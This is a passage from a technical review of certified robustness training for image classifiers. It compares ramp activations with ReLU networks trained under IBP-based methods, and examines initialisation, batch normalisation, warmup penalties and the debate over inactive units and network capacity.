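A gain in what the network can represent should depend less on the training bounds. But the comparison between IBP and CROWN-IBP is not decisive evidence, because CROWN-IBP starts with lower errors, which leaves less room for improvement, and the gain at 2/255 with IBP includes the noise on r.

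The two explanations also overlap. The white pixel in the example has a narrower interval because the unit has a second flat region. Narrower intervals probably account for most of the gain at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and two-valued features for much of the gain on MNIST. A test could keep the ramp through warmup and then gradually raise every r until no unit reaches it, leaving a ReLU network. If the gain remained, it would come from easier training and not from what right-dead units represent.

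### Extra parameters, larger networks and computation

The ramp adds one parameter per unit, but the MNIST results are strong evidence that this extra size alone doesn't explain why ramp networks do better. DM-Small with a zero-slope ramp has a verified error of 13.55%, compared with 14.80% for DM-Large with ReLU, even though DM-Large has far more weights.

Lyu and colleagues also compared their CIFAR-10 ramp networks with four ReLU architectures from earlier work, which they describe as larger than DM-Large. At 8/255, the verified errors were:

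| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| DM-Large, annealed ramp | 67.26% | 65.19% |
| CNN-7 with batch normalisation, ReLU | 69.56% | 66.62% |
| DenseNet, ReLU | 69.59% | 67.57% |
| WideResNet, ReLU | 70.04% | 67.77% |
| ResNeXt, ReLU | 70.41% | 68.25% |

The ReLU networks differ from one another by less than two points, and the ramp network beats the best of them by 2.30 points with IBP and 1.43 with CROWN-IBP. The ReLU networks therefore did not lack ordinary capacity. However, the figures again come from different teams, and the larger networks may have needed different settings to make use of their size.

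On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, replacing ReLU with a zero-slope ramp in IBP training lowered verified error from 87.96% to 84.99% for CNN-7 and from 85.15% to 82.94% for a WideResNet. Both ramp networks also had lower verified error than the same architectures with ReLU trained with CROWN-IBP (87.31% and 84.14%). Clean error fell by 2.57 points in the WideResNet but rose by 0.23 in CNN-7. The ReLU figures are also copied here.

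The ramp adds little computation with IBP but much more with CROWN-IBP. Over the full 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10, the measured times add up to roughly 40 GPU-hours for a ramp network with IBP, 169 for a ReLU network with CROWN-IBP and 314 for a ramp network with CROWN-IBP. At 8/255, the ramp with IBP came within 0.32 points of the verified error of ReLU with CROWN-IBP, using about a quarter of the computation. At 2/255, its verified error was 1.81 points higher than that of ReLU with CROWN-IBP, and it made many more errors on unperturbed images. On MNIST at 0.4, its verified error was lower (10.90% against 12.06%).

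### Beside the results of 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly keeps ReLU and changes the loss. In the CTBENCH benchmark, Mao and colleagues tuned both plain IBP and MTL-IBP, which mixes the loss under attack with the IBP loss. Two methods from 2026 train the certified network to imitate a teacher, a network trained on attacks. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the certified network imitates the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, in which it imitates the teacher's output probabilities.

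The table shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The ramp's accuracies were calculated from its errors, and the CC-Dist figures are means over six runs.

| Method | Network | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, annealed ramp (2021) | DM-Large | 65.83 / 52.54 | 44.72 / 32.91 |
| CROWN-IBP, annealed ramp (2021) | DM-Large | 71.82 / 56.63 | 48.06 / 34.92 |
| IBP, ReLU (2025) | CNN-7 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
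| MTL-IBP, ReLU (2025) | CNN-7 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| CC-Dist, ReLU (2026) | CNN-7 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| AD-CERT, ReLU (2026) | CNN-7 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |

The ramp figures come from CROWN-LBP, an incomplete verifier, while the later studies used complete verifiers. A stronger verifier might certify more images for the ramp networks, but it couldn't close the gap at 2/255. PGD caused errors on 39.17% of images in the ramp network trained with CROWN-IBP, so that network's certified accuracy can't exceed 60.83%, which is below MTL-IBP's 64.41%.

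At 8/255 the ramp network comes much closer to later methods. Its certified accuracy of 34.92% is 0.92 points below AD-CERT's and within the confidence interval from De Palma's own runs of MTL-IBP (mean 35.06% ± 0.47). The later methods improve mainly on clean accuracy at this radius, by around six points or more. The ramp network's accuracy under PGD attack, 37.95%, is an upper limit on its certified accuracy, so a complete verifier could conceivably put it level with the newest ReLU networks or ahead of them.

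Better training of ReLU networks has raised certified accuracy at least as much as switching to the ramp did. With IBP at 8/255, the copied ReLU baseline had a certified accuracy of 29.19%, and the annealed ramp reached 32.74% under the same verifier. The tuned ReLU network of Mao and colleagues reached 35.28% with better initialisation, regularisation and batch normalisation, but it also used a different architecture and a complete verifier. On Tiny-ImageNet, the tuned CNN-7 with ReLU and IBP has a certified accuracy of 19.82%, against 15.01% for the CNN-7 with a ramp. The benchmark tables of Mao and colleagues and of Melis and colleagues include no ramp networks, so they don't show whether the ramp would add to these improvements. It may not, because the new initialisation and regularisation also limit the width of early intervals.

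The certified accuracy reported for a single method can differ by several points between papers. CC-Dist's published certified accuracy at 2/255 was 64.60% for one run, but Melis and colleagues got 59.80% when they trained it in their own setup, a difference they attribute mainly to the teacher. This 4.8-point gap is larger than most of the ramp's gains over ReLU, so the paired runs on the smaller MNIST networks are better evidence for the ramp than any ranking against later methods.

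In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255. It reaches 40.39%, more than four points above AD-CERT. SortNet does not use ReLU, and its architecture limits how fast its output can change. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. At 2/255, however, SortNet's certified accuracy is only 56.94%, about the same as that of the 2021 ramp network trained with CROWN-IBP.

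## Balancing neuron states while keeping ReLU

Shi and colleagues kept ReLU and tried to reduce the number of inactive units by changing how the network was trained. They chose smaller initial weights, put batch normalisation after every layer but the last, and added two penalties to the loss during warmup. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their best ReLU network reached about the same verified error after 160 epochs as the best ramp network did after 3,200.

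### Initial weights that stop intervals from growing

At initialisation, the average interval width grows by a factor of (n/2) · E|W| from one hidden layer to the next, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. Shi and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and choose its standard deviation σ so that this factor equals 1. The average absolute value of such a weight is σ√(2/π), so

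(n/2) · σ√(2/π) = 1, which gives σ = √(2π)/n

Under Xavier initialisation the weights shrink as 1/√n, and here they shrink as 1/n. The two methods barely differ in the first layer of CNN-7 but differ greatly in its hidden fully connected layer, which has 32,768 inputs:

| Inputs per unit | Xavier: standard deviation | Xavier: growth factor | IBP initialisation: standard deviation | IBP initialisation: growth factor |
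|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.11 | 1.30 | 0.093 | 1 |
| 576 | 0.024 | 6.00 | 0.0044 | 1 |
| 1,152 | 0.017 | 8.48 | 0.0022 | 1 |
| 32,768 | 0.0032 | 45.25 | 0.000076 | 1 |

Smaller weights also shrink the signal. With the new σ, the ratio of a unit's typical pre-activation to the typical size of its inputs is √(2π/n), or about 1/72 in the fully connected layer. Xavier initialisation keeps this ratio at 0.58 for every n. The intervals stop growing, but the smaller weights shrink the differences between images by the same factor as the intervals. Shi and colleagues note that the weaker signal may harm early warmup, when ε is small and training is close to standard.

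In networks with skip connections, the interval widths of a layer's input and output add up, which doubles the growth factor. Shi and colleagues suggest halving the weights that follow each skip connection.

### Batch normalisation with clean statistics

Batch normalisation replaces a pre-activation z with a(z − μ)/s + b, where μ and s are the unit's mean and standard deviation over the batch, and a and b are learned. Shi and colleagues compute μ and s from the unperturbed images and apply the same formula to both bounds:

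l′ = a(l − μ)/s + b

u′ = a(u − μ)/s + b

If a is negative, the two bounds swap places. Every point in the box goes through the same formula, so the new interval is still valid. It might not be valid if the lower and upper bounds each had their own statistics.

Subtracting the mean spreads a unit's pre-activations across zero. Suppose a batch has three images, and the unit's intervals are 0.2 wide and centred on its clean pre-activations. With a = 1 and b = 0, the mean is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.245:

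| Image | Interval before | State | Interval after | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1.0, −0.8] | Inactive | [−1.63, −0.82] | Inactive |
| 2 | [−0.7, −0.5] | Inactive | [−0.41, 0.41] | Unstable |
| 3 | [−0.4, −0.2] | Inactive | [0.82, 1.63] | Active |

With normalisation, this unit gets a gradient from two of the three images instead of none. Normalisation also cancels the unit's bias, because lowering the bias lowers the mean by the same amount. Training can still push the unit below zero on every image through the learned shift b, which helps explain why about three-quarters of the units in Shi and colleagues' normalised network were inactive.

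The intervals in the example become four times as wide because s is less than 1. Shi and colleagues point out that their initialisation makes s small, so normalisation partly undoes the initialisation's effect. In fact, if all of a layer's weights shrink by the same factor, μ and s shrink too, and the normalised intervals stay the same except for the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a fully normalised network, the new initialisation should therefore make almost no difference to the hidden layers before the first training step.

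The new initialisation did narrow the intervals once training began. In the first epoch, the logarithm of the growth in width from the input to the last layer was 11.56, against 16.29 without the new initialisation. If these are natural logarithms, the intervals were about 110 times narrower. By the fourth epoch they were only about half as wide as without it. A likely reason is that training replaces the small random weights with learned ones almost at once. The optimiser, Adam, initially changes each weight by about the learning rate of 0.0005, which is more than six times the standard deviation of the new weights in the fully connected layer. Part of the gap may also come from the output layer, which has no normalisation.

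Shi and colleagues also tested the two parts of normalisation separately, with these results for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Subtract the mean | Divide by the standard deviation | Active | Inactive | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.37% | 90.57% | 69.91% |
| Yes | No | 13.48% | 84.73% | 68.07% |
| No | Yes | 16.94% | 80.40% | 67.78% |
| Yes | Yes | 21.30% | 75.90% | 65.58% |

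Dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of active units more than subtracting the mean did. Dividing both bounds by a positive number can't itself change a unit's state, so the additional active units must have come from its effect on later training. Shi and colleagues conjecture that rescaling makes optimisation easier, so that training relies less on switching units off to reduce the certified loss. If so, the higher share of active units is partly a result of better training rather than its cause.

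### Two penalties during warmup

The first penalty limits how much the intervals grow. Let D_i be the average width of the pre-activation intervals in layer i over the batch, D_0 the average width at the input, and m the number of hidden layers. With a tolerance τ, which Shi and colleagues set to 0.5, the penalty is

L_tightness = (1/(τm)) Σ max(0, τ − D_0/D_i)

where the sum runs over the hidden layers. A layer adds nothing if its intervals are on average at most twice as wide as those at the input. If they are four times as wide, the term in the sum is 0.25. At 100 times it is 0.49 and at 1,000 times 0.499, so the penalty hardly changes once the intervals are very wide, and its gradient almost disappears. This is probably why, as Shi and colleagues observe, the new initialisation makes the penalty easier to optimise.

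The tightness penalty can also worsen the imbalance. Like Tsay's penalty on the average width, it pushes centres down in every hidden layer but the last.

The second penalty works against that pressure. Let c_j be the centre of unit j's pre-activation interval and c̄ the average centre in the layer. Two ratios compare the active units with the inactive ones:

α = (sum of c_j over active units) / (−sum of c_j over inactive units)

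β = (sum of (c_j − c̄)² over active units) / (sum of (c_j − c̄)² over inactive units)

The first compares how much the two groups contribute to the layer's mean, and the second how much they contribute to its variance. The penalty is

L_balance = (1/(τm)) Σ [max(0, τ − min(α, 1/α)) + max(0, τ − min(β, 1/β))]

With τ = 0.5, a layer adds nothing if both ratios lie between 0.5 and 2. Shi and colleagues apply the penalty only when there is at least one active and one inactive unit, since almost every unit is unstable when training starts. Here is a layer of five units:

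| Unit | Interval | Centre | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.4, 1.2] | 0.8 | Active |
| 2 | [−0.2, 0.6] | 0.2 | Unstable |
| 3 | [−0.9, −0.1] | −0.5 | Inactive |
| 4 | [−1.1, −0.3] | −0.7 | Inactive |
| 5 | [−1.2, −0.4] | −0.8 | Inactive |

The active unit contributes 0.8 and the inactive units 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.0, so α = 0.8/2.0 = 0.4, which is 0.1 below the tolerance. The average centre is −0.2, so β = 1.0/(0.09 + 0.25 + 0.36) = 1.43, which is within the range. If this were the only hidden layer, the penalty would be 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

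Gradient descent on this penalty raises α by moving either the active unit's centre up or the inactive units' centres up towards zero. The second effect is valuable because an inactive ReLU unit gets no gradient from the certified loss. The penalty uses the bounds before ReLU is applied, so its gradient reaches the weights of inactive units and pushes these units towards becoming active.

However, the penalty compares centres and doesn't count units. In the example, raising the active unit's centre from 0.8 to 2.0 would bring α to 1 even if all three inactive units stayed inactive. The second ratio makes this harder. If all active units had the same centre, all inactive units had another, and none were unstable, β would equal the number of inactive units divided by the number of active ones. Then the penalty would be zero only if neither group was more than twice as large as the other. (In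 the example, raising the active unit's centre to 2.0 would increase β to about 2.5, outside the allowed range.)

The final network had 3.6 inactive units for every active one, which would exceed that limit if centres were uniform within each group. Real centres vary, which changes β, and the penalty is no longer in force at the end of training. The full loss is

L = L_certified + λ(L_tightness + L_balance), with λ = λ₀(1 − ε/ε_target)

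so both penalties fade as ε grows and disappear when it reaches its target. Shi and colleagues used λ₀ = 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Trying values from 0.1 to 2 on CIFAR-10 gave verified errors between 65.42% and 66.91%, so the exact weight matters only moderately. The penalties increased total training time by about 9%.

### Which measures lowered the error

To separate the effects, Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with different combinations of the measures. They ran each combination five times with a schedule of 160 epochs and five times with one of 70, which had 20 epochs of warmup instead of 80. The table shows mean verified error in per cent:

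| Normalisation | IBP initialisation | Tightness penalty | Balance penalty | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | 70.18 | 69.43 |
| Convolutional layers only | No | No | No | 71.12 | 69.21 |
| Every hidden layer | No | No | No | 69.88 | 67.01 |
| Every hidden layer | Yes | No | No | 69.60 | 67.63 |
| Every hidden layer | Yes | Yes | No | 68.96 | 66.74 |
| Every hidden layer | Yes | No | Yes | 69.38 | 66.46 |
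| Every hidden layer | No | Yes | Yes | 69.29 | 66.34 |
| Every hidden layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | 68.81 | 65.58 |

Over 160 epochs, normalisation lowered verified error by 2.42 points, and the other measures lowered it by another 1.43. Nearly all of the gain from normalisation came from the single hidden fully connected layer, which added 2.20 points to the 0.22 gained by normalising the convolutional layers. That layer has just 512 units, compared with 32,768 in the last convolutional layer alone, so activating more of them could hardly change the network's overall share of active units. Either the states in this layer matter far more than those in other layers, or normalisation helps in another way. Intervals also grow most in this layer at initialisation.

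Without the penalties, the new initialisation raised the error slightly, from 67.01% to 67.63%. With both penalties, it lowered the error from 66.34% to 65.58%, which fits the idea that the initialisation mainly makes the tightness penalty easier to optimise.

Over 160 epochs, adding the balance penalty to normalisation and initialisation lowered verified error from 67.63% to 66.46%. Adding it when the tightness penalty was already in place lowered the error from 66.74% to 65.58%. Both gains are about 1.2 points, well above the standard deviation between runs, which was between 0.2 and 0.44 points in these four settings.

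Over 70 epochs, the same two comparisons give gains of only 0.22 and 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. This doesn't fit well with the view that imbalance is what holds back fast training. Shi and colleagues found that a shorter warmup leaves more units inactive, so the balance penalty should help more in this shorter schedule. But the penalty applies only during warmup, and it may need more than 20 epochs to work.

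The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of balancing unit states, because these measures also have other effects. Normalisation makes ordinary training easier, the tightness penalty changes the scale of the loss and its gradients, and the balance penalty moves the centres even of units that stay inactive. A cleaner test would compare networks with similar interval widths but different shares of active units.

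In the table that splits normalisation into its two parts, the row with full normalisation has the same error as the complete method, so the row without normalisation probably also includes the new initialisation and both penalties. If so, these measures did not reduce the error without normalisation, since the error was 69.91% with them and 69.43% for plain IBP. Shi and colleagues explain that, without normalisation, training can satisfy the tightness penalty just by making the network's outputs small.

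The other result comes from CROWN-IBP, whose linear relaxation is exact for active units too. Normalisation lowered its verified error from 68.02% to 66.93%, and from 76.11% to 68.80% in a less demanding version that bounds the loss directly instead of each class's margin. Normalisation therefore also helps where the training bounds favour inactive units less. The initialisation and penalties made no significant difference to CROWN-IBP. This would make sense if they correct problems specific to interval bounds, but this result doesn't show whether the main problem is loose bounds or unbalanced states.

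The complete method also lowered verified error in larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the error fell from 67.45% to 65.91% for a normalised Wide-ResNet and from 68.28% to 66.91% for a ResNeXt. On Tiny-ImageNet, the error of CNN-7 fell much less, from 82.84% to 82.36%.

### Comparison with the ramp

Shi and colleagues compared their best runs with the published results for ParamRamp trained with CROWN-IBP. Their lowest verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 65.03%, against 65.08% for ParamRamp. On MNIST at 0.4, it was 10.82%, against 10.61% for ParamRamp. Their means over five runs, 65.58% and 11.03%, are slightly worse than ParamRamp's single-run results. Shi and colleagues used IBP for verification, while the ParamRamp figures come from the tighter CROWN-LBP.

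Using IBP for both training and verification gives a closer comparison. These are verified errors in per cent, with the ramp results from Lyu and colleagues' annealed version:

| Setting | ReLU, normalisation only | ReLU, all measures | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 48.75 | 47.15 | 47.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 67.01 | 65.58 | 67.26 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 12.03 | 11.03 | 10.90 |

The table can't show which activation function is better, because the ReLU networks are CNN-7 and the ramp networks are DM-Large, which has no batch normalisation in its standard form. The ramp's largest gain over the ReLU baseline was 7.35 points, at 2/255, but a normalised CNN-7 with ReLU gained 6.44 points over the same baseline even without the initialisation or the penalties.

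The main advantage of Shi and colleagues' method is its speed. Training took about 2.6 hours on one GPU. They estimate about 153 GPU-hours for CROWN-IBP with ParamRamp, using an overhead that Lyu and colleagues measured on MNIST. The overhead on CIFAR-10 was higher, so the true difference is probably larger.

The two approaches are compatible, since a ramp network can also use normalisation and start from smaller weights. But the balance penalty would need a new definition, because it counts every unit with l > 0 as active. That would include right-dead ramp units, which block perturbations. Neither team reported results for the combination.

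### Corrections to batch normalisation

Mao and colleagues found two faults in how earlier certified training code handled batch normalisation. The first occurred when a batch was too large for the graphics card's memory. The code split the batch into smaller groups and added up their gradients, but it normalised each group with its own statistics. Smaller groups give noisier statistics, so accumulating gradients did not reproduce training on the full batch. The corrected code first computes statistics for the full batch, which requires one extra forward pass.

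The second fault affects methods that combine a clean loss with a robust one. The code typically ran the attack and computed the robust loss with running averages from earlier batches, but computed the clean loss with statistics from the current batch. The two losses were therefore computed on slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues now set the statistics once per batch, from clean images, and use them for the attack and every term of the loss.

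Their IBP networks reached a certified accuracy of 55.99% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 35.28% at 8/255, compared with 52.85% and 34.97% for the best published IBP results that they list. However, they also tuned the regularisation to reduce overfitting and used a complete verifier, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed.

Researchers still disagree on which images should supply the statistics. De Palma takes them from attacked images, because training uses no clean images after the first epoch. All terms of the loss share these statistics, but the attack uses the running averages. Mao and colleagues avoid this mismatch. The published results differ in too many other ways to show which choice is better.

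### Why ReLU is still the standard choice

Shi and colleagues' measures, unlike ParamRamp, have become standard in certified training. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues use the IBP initialisation for every certified method, make batch normalisation a fixed part of the network, and apply the warmup penalties. De Palma uses the same initialisation and penalties with CNN-7 and defines the task as training a ReLU network. Melis and colleagues build their method on CTBENCH, also use CNN-7, and claim the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks.

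Studies keep ReLU partly so that their results can be compared with earlier ones. Mao et al. and Melis et al. both say they chose CNN-7 to match recent work, and each new ReLU result makes it harder for the next study to use a different activation function.

Verification software also supports ReLU better. The newest methods rely on complete verifiers, which usually split unstable units into their linear pieces, and smooth functions such as tanh have no linear pieces. De Palma replaced ReLU with tanh in CNN-7 and used CROWN to verify the network, because the complete verifier used for the main results didn't support it.

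At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the tanh network trained with CC-Dist classified 72.38% of unperturbed images correctly and was certified on 49.42%. The ReLU networks averaged 81.59% and 64.43%. The certified figures aren't comparable, because the tanh network was verified with CROWN, which is weaker than the verifier used for the ReLU networks. The nine-point gap in clean accuracy doesn't depend on the verifier, but better tuning might narrow it, since the experiment tested whether distillation also works with tanh and kept most settings from the ReLU experiments.

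Verifier support is a weaker argument against the ramp. Two ReLU units in successive layers can reproduce a ramp whose outer segments have zero slope, so a ReLU verifier could handle a ramp network rewritten this way. This would double the number of ReLU units, but the verifier would need to split a unit only at the bends its interval crosses.

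## Whether inactive neurons cost a network capacity

A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent. Shi and colleagues argue that inactive units are effectively unused, so a network with too many of them loses capacity and classifies less accurately. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, however, two newer training methods left fewer units active than IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.1 but had higher clean and certified accuracy.

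### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the capacity argument has four steps:

1. A unit that is inactive around an image contributes nothing to the network's output there.
2. A smaller network would therefore compute the same function around that image.
3. The network can therefore represent less than its size suggests.
4. Because it can represent less, it is less accurate.

The first two steps are sound, because an inactive ReLU unit outputs zero on the whole box. The third step follows only if the same units are inactive around every image. Otherwise the smaller network differs from image to image, and a unit that is inactive around some images can still add a bend to the function elsewhere.

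A network with a single input x between 0 and 3 makes this concrete. It has three hidden units, each of which adds its own bias to x and applies ReLU, and its output is h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃. Take three images at x = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with ε = 0.2. The table compares four choices of biases:

| Biases | Active units around the three images | Utilisation | Output between 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, −2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 67% | Three straight pieces |
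| 0, −1, −4 | 1, 2 and 2 | 56% | Two straight pieces |
| 0, 1, −4 | 2, 2 and 2 | 67% | One straight line |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3, 3 and 3 | 100% | One straight line |

ReLU networks get their bends from units that are on for some inputs and off for others, so high utilisation does not mean high capacity. A unit with a bias of −4 is off for every x up to 3, so deleting it changes nothing over that range. With a bias of −2, the third unit is still inactive around two of the three images, but deleting it would remove a bend. Two of the networks have a utilisation of 67%, but one has three pieces and the other is a straight line. The network with full utilisation is also a straight line, which needs only one unit and an output bias.

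Counting the possible sets of active units leads to the same conclusion. If 10 of a layer's 100 units are active for each image, there are about 17 trillion possible sets, exactly as many as if 90 are active.

The fourth step depends on the task. If the image at 0.5 belongs to one class and the other two images to another, a straight line separates them and bends don't help. If the middle image belongs to one class and the outer two to the other, the network needs a bend, but two pieces are enough. Likewise, if a tenth of the 512 units in CNN-7's hidden fully connected layer were active around an image, about 51 signals would remain for scoring ten classes. Whether that is too few has to be tested.

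Shi and colleagues' concern about blocked gradients is separate from the question of capacity. A network might be able to represent a good classifier with the units it has, but training might fail to find it because inactive units don't learn. Testing this requires comparing trained networks, and the most informative comparisons involve methods that put less pressure on units to become inactive.

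### Losses that rely less on intervals

Three newer methods rely less on intervals than IBP does. SABR uses a smaller box, TAPS uses intervals in only some of the layers, and MTL-IBP gives the interval loss less weight. Their losses are not guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss. This doesn't weaken the certificates, because a verifier still checks the trained network on the full box.

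Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR as a way to avoid over-regularisation, meaning that loose bounds constrain the weights more than robustness requires. It computes the loss in four steps:

1. Run a PGD attack on the full box of radius ε and keep the point with the highest loss.
2. Choose a smaller radius λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Move the point inwards until a box of this smaller radius fits around it inside the full box.
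4. Propagate the small box with IBP and compute the usual certified loss.

This becomes training on attacks as λ approaches zero, and ordinary IBP at λ = 1. In the two-pixel network with ε = 0.2, the attack lowers x₂ from 0.3 to 0.1, where the margin reaches its true minimum of 0.2. With λ = 0.4, the small box has a radius of 0.08, so its centre moves back to x₂ = 0.18. IBP then gives a lower bound of 0.04 on the margin, compared with −0.2 for the full box. The loss is 0.67, between 0.60 for the attack and 0.80 for IBP on the full box.

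Shrinking the box narrows the intervals after ReLU especially sharply in a network with many inactive units. For a very small box, the average interval width after ReLU is the width before it multiplied by the share of active units. For a very large box, nearly every unit is unstable and ReLU halves the average width. Müller and colleagues prove that if negative centres are more common than positive ones, the average width after ReLU grows more than proportionally with the width before it. In their example, where the centres are normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, doubling the radius before ReLU from 0.5 to 1 raises the average radius after it from about 0.02 to 0.10. SABR can therefore reduce the interval pressure by much more than λ alone suggests.

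*TAPS* (2023) splits the network in two. IBP carries the box through the first layers, and a PGD attack then searches the resulting box of intermediate values for the point that gives the highest loss in the remaining layers. IBP overestimates the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. Training must pass a gradient from the attack's point back to the interval bounds, but this gradient isn't well defined, so a component called the gradient connector supplies a substitute. In the two-pixel network, TAPS would gain nothing over IBP, because the intervals lose the relation between the hidden units before the attack begins. It has an advantage in deeper networks, where intervals would continue to widen.

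MTL-IBP computes the attack loss and the IBP loss separately and adds them. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) defines it as

L = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP

In the two-pixel example, the loss is 0.70 with α = 0.5 and barely above the attack loss of 0.60 with α = 0.02.

Mao and colleagues tuned these methods for the highest certified accuracy, though they kept some settings from earlier work. The final settings relied far less on intervals at small radii than at large ones:

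| Setting | SABR: λ | TAPS: hidden layers under attack, out of six | MTL-IBP: α |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |

If interval pressure alone determined how many units stay active, MTL-IBP with α = 0.02 should leave many more units active than IBP does.

### Utilisation in the 2025 benchmark

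Mao and colleagues measured model utilisation in CNN-7 networks with batch normalisation. They compared the certified training methods with two adversarial training methods, PGD and the newer EDAC, which is designed to make robustness generalise better to new images.

Their text gives exact utilisation only for ordinary training: 42.99% on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10. More than half of the units are therefore off for a typical image even without robust training. Shi and colleagues' state counts imply a utilisation of 21% to 24% for their normalised CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or roughly 60% to 67% of the ordinary network's. The robustly trained network does use fewer of its units, but the difference is much smaller than one might infer from a figure of 76% inactive units.

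On MNIST at 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer units active than IBP. At 0.3, they kept more units active, which IBP failed to do. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent, and the last two columns give the mean and standard deviation of certified accuracy over three runs:

| Method | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1: three runs | 0.3: three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.25 ± 0.03 | 93.82 ± 0.10 |
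| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 98.50 ± 0.04 | 93.90 ± 0.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 98.31 ± 0.06 | 93.82 ± 0.21 |

At 0.1, TAPS's lead over IBP in certified accuracy is clearly larger than the variation between runs. MTL-IBP's lead shrinks from 0.11 points to 0.06 when averaged over three runs, and could be due to chance. Both methods have reliably higher clean accuracy than IBP, by about 0.3 points.

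Mao and colleagues suggest that TAPS and MTL-IBP keep more units active at radius 0.3 because better performance requires them. The results provide little support for this, since the higher utilisation brought no dependable gain in certified accuracy. MTL-IBP has the same mean certified accuracy as IBP, and TAPS's lead of 0.08 points is within the variation between runs. The only clear gain is in MTL-IBP's clean accuracy, which is 0.20 points higher than IBP's. With more extensive tuning, Kaulen and colleagues obtained an IBP network with 94.00% certified accuracy at this radius, compared with 93.73% for the MTL-IBP network they list.

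On CIFAR-10, networks trained on attacks activated more units at the larger radius, as they did on MNIST, but networks trained with certified methods did not. Mao and colleagues conclude that certified training has not fully solved the utilisation problem, especially at large radii. The newer certified methods also lost nearly all of their lead in certified accuracy at the larger radius. MTL-IBP's mean was 64.00% at 2/255, compared with 55.32% for IBP, but at 8/255 the means were 35.23% and 34.99%. MTL-IBP still had much higher clean accuracy at 8/255 (53.72% against 48.74%).

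The two attack-based methods, EDAC and PGD training, also differed mainly at large radii. Mao and colleagues report that EDAC adjusts its utilisation much as TAPS and MTL-IBP do on MNIST, and is more accurate under attack than PGD training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was 42.48% at 8/255, compared with 35.93% for PGD training, but the two were nearly equal at 2/255. This is consistent with the idea that a network needs more active units to resist larger perturbations. But EDAC changes the training procedure as well as the number of active units, and Mao and colleagues found no consistent pattern in utilisation across datasets.

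### Harm, symptom or useful sparsity

Low utilisation could be harmful in itself, as Shi and colleagues argue. It could also be a symptom of over-regularisation, which deactivates units but does the harm by restricting the weights. Or it could be useful sparsity, if a task needs only a few active units per image and activating more would add uncertainty to the bounds.

TAPS on MNIST at radius 0.1 is a counterexample to the claim that fewer active units always mean lower accuracy. But it doesn't show that inactivity is harmless, because TAPS might have done better with more active units. The methods also differed in their tuned settings. At this radius, TAPS and MTL-IBP gave 30% of the weight to the loss on unperturbed images and IBP gave it none, which alone might explain their higher clean accuracy. MTL-IBP also penalized the absolute size of the network's weights five times as strongly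 as IBP, which might have switched units off, but TAPS had half of IBP's penalty and still ended up with fewer active units.

A correlation across a handful of methods can therefore refute a universal rule, but it can't isolate the effect of utilisation. Mao and colleagues' proposal that good methods keep the utilisation a task requires is also hard to test with such a correlation. Unless someone measures the required utilisation independently, any level found in an accurate network will appear to be the required one.

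The evidence for over-regularisation is stronger at small radii. Mao and colleagues also measured the tightness of each network's IBP bounds. At the smaller radius on each dataset, networks with looser bounds always had higher certified accuracy. Utilisation predicts accuracy much less well, and on MNIST at 0.1 the comparison of IBP with TAPS shows the opposite of what the capacity argument implies. When Mao and colleagues weakened the interval pressure in SABR and MTL-IBP step by step on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both rose at first. Beyond a certain point, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell sharply.

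In the same networks at 2/255, IBP's bounds marked 3.42% of units as unstable in the MTL-IBP network and 1.26% in the IBP network. A verifier using only intervals certified 0.62% of test images for the MTL-IBP network, while a complete verifier certified 64.41%. For the IBP network, the figures were 54.22% and 55.99%. MTL-IBP therefore achieved its higher accuracy by giving up tight intervals. Only unstable units can make a ReLU network nonlinear within an input box, so having slightly more of them may matter more than having more active ones.

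Training can also avoid the interval loss entirely. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, trained on attacks over a larger region than the one they wanted to certify, and added this penalty for each unit:

½ · max(0, −l) · max(0, u)

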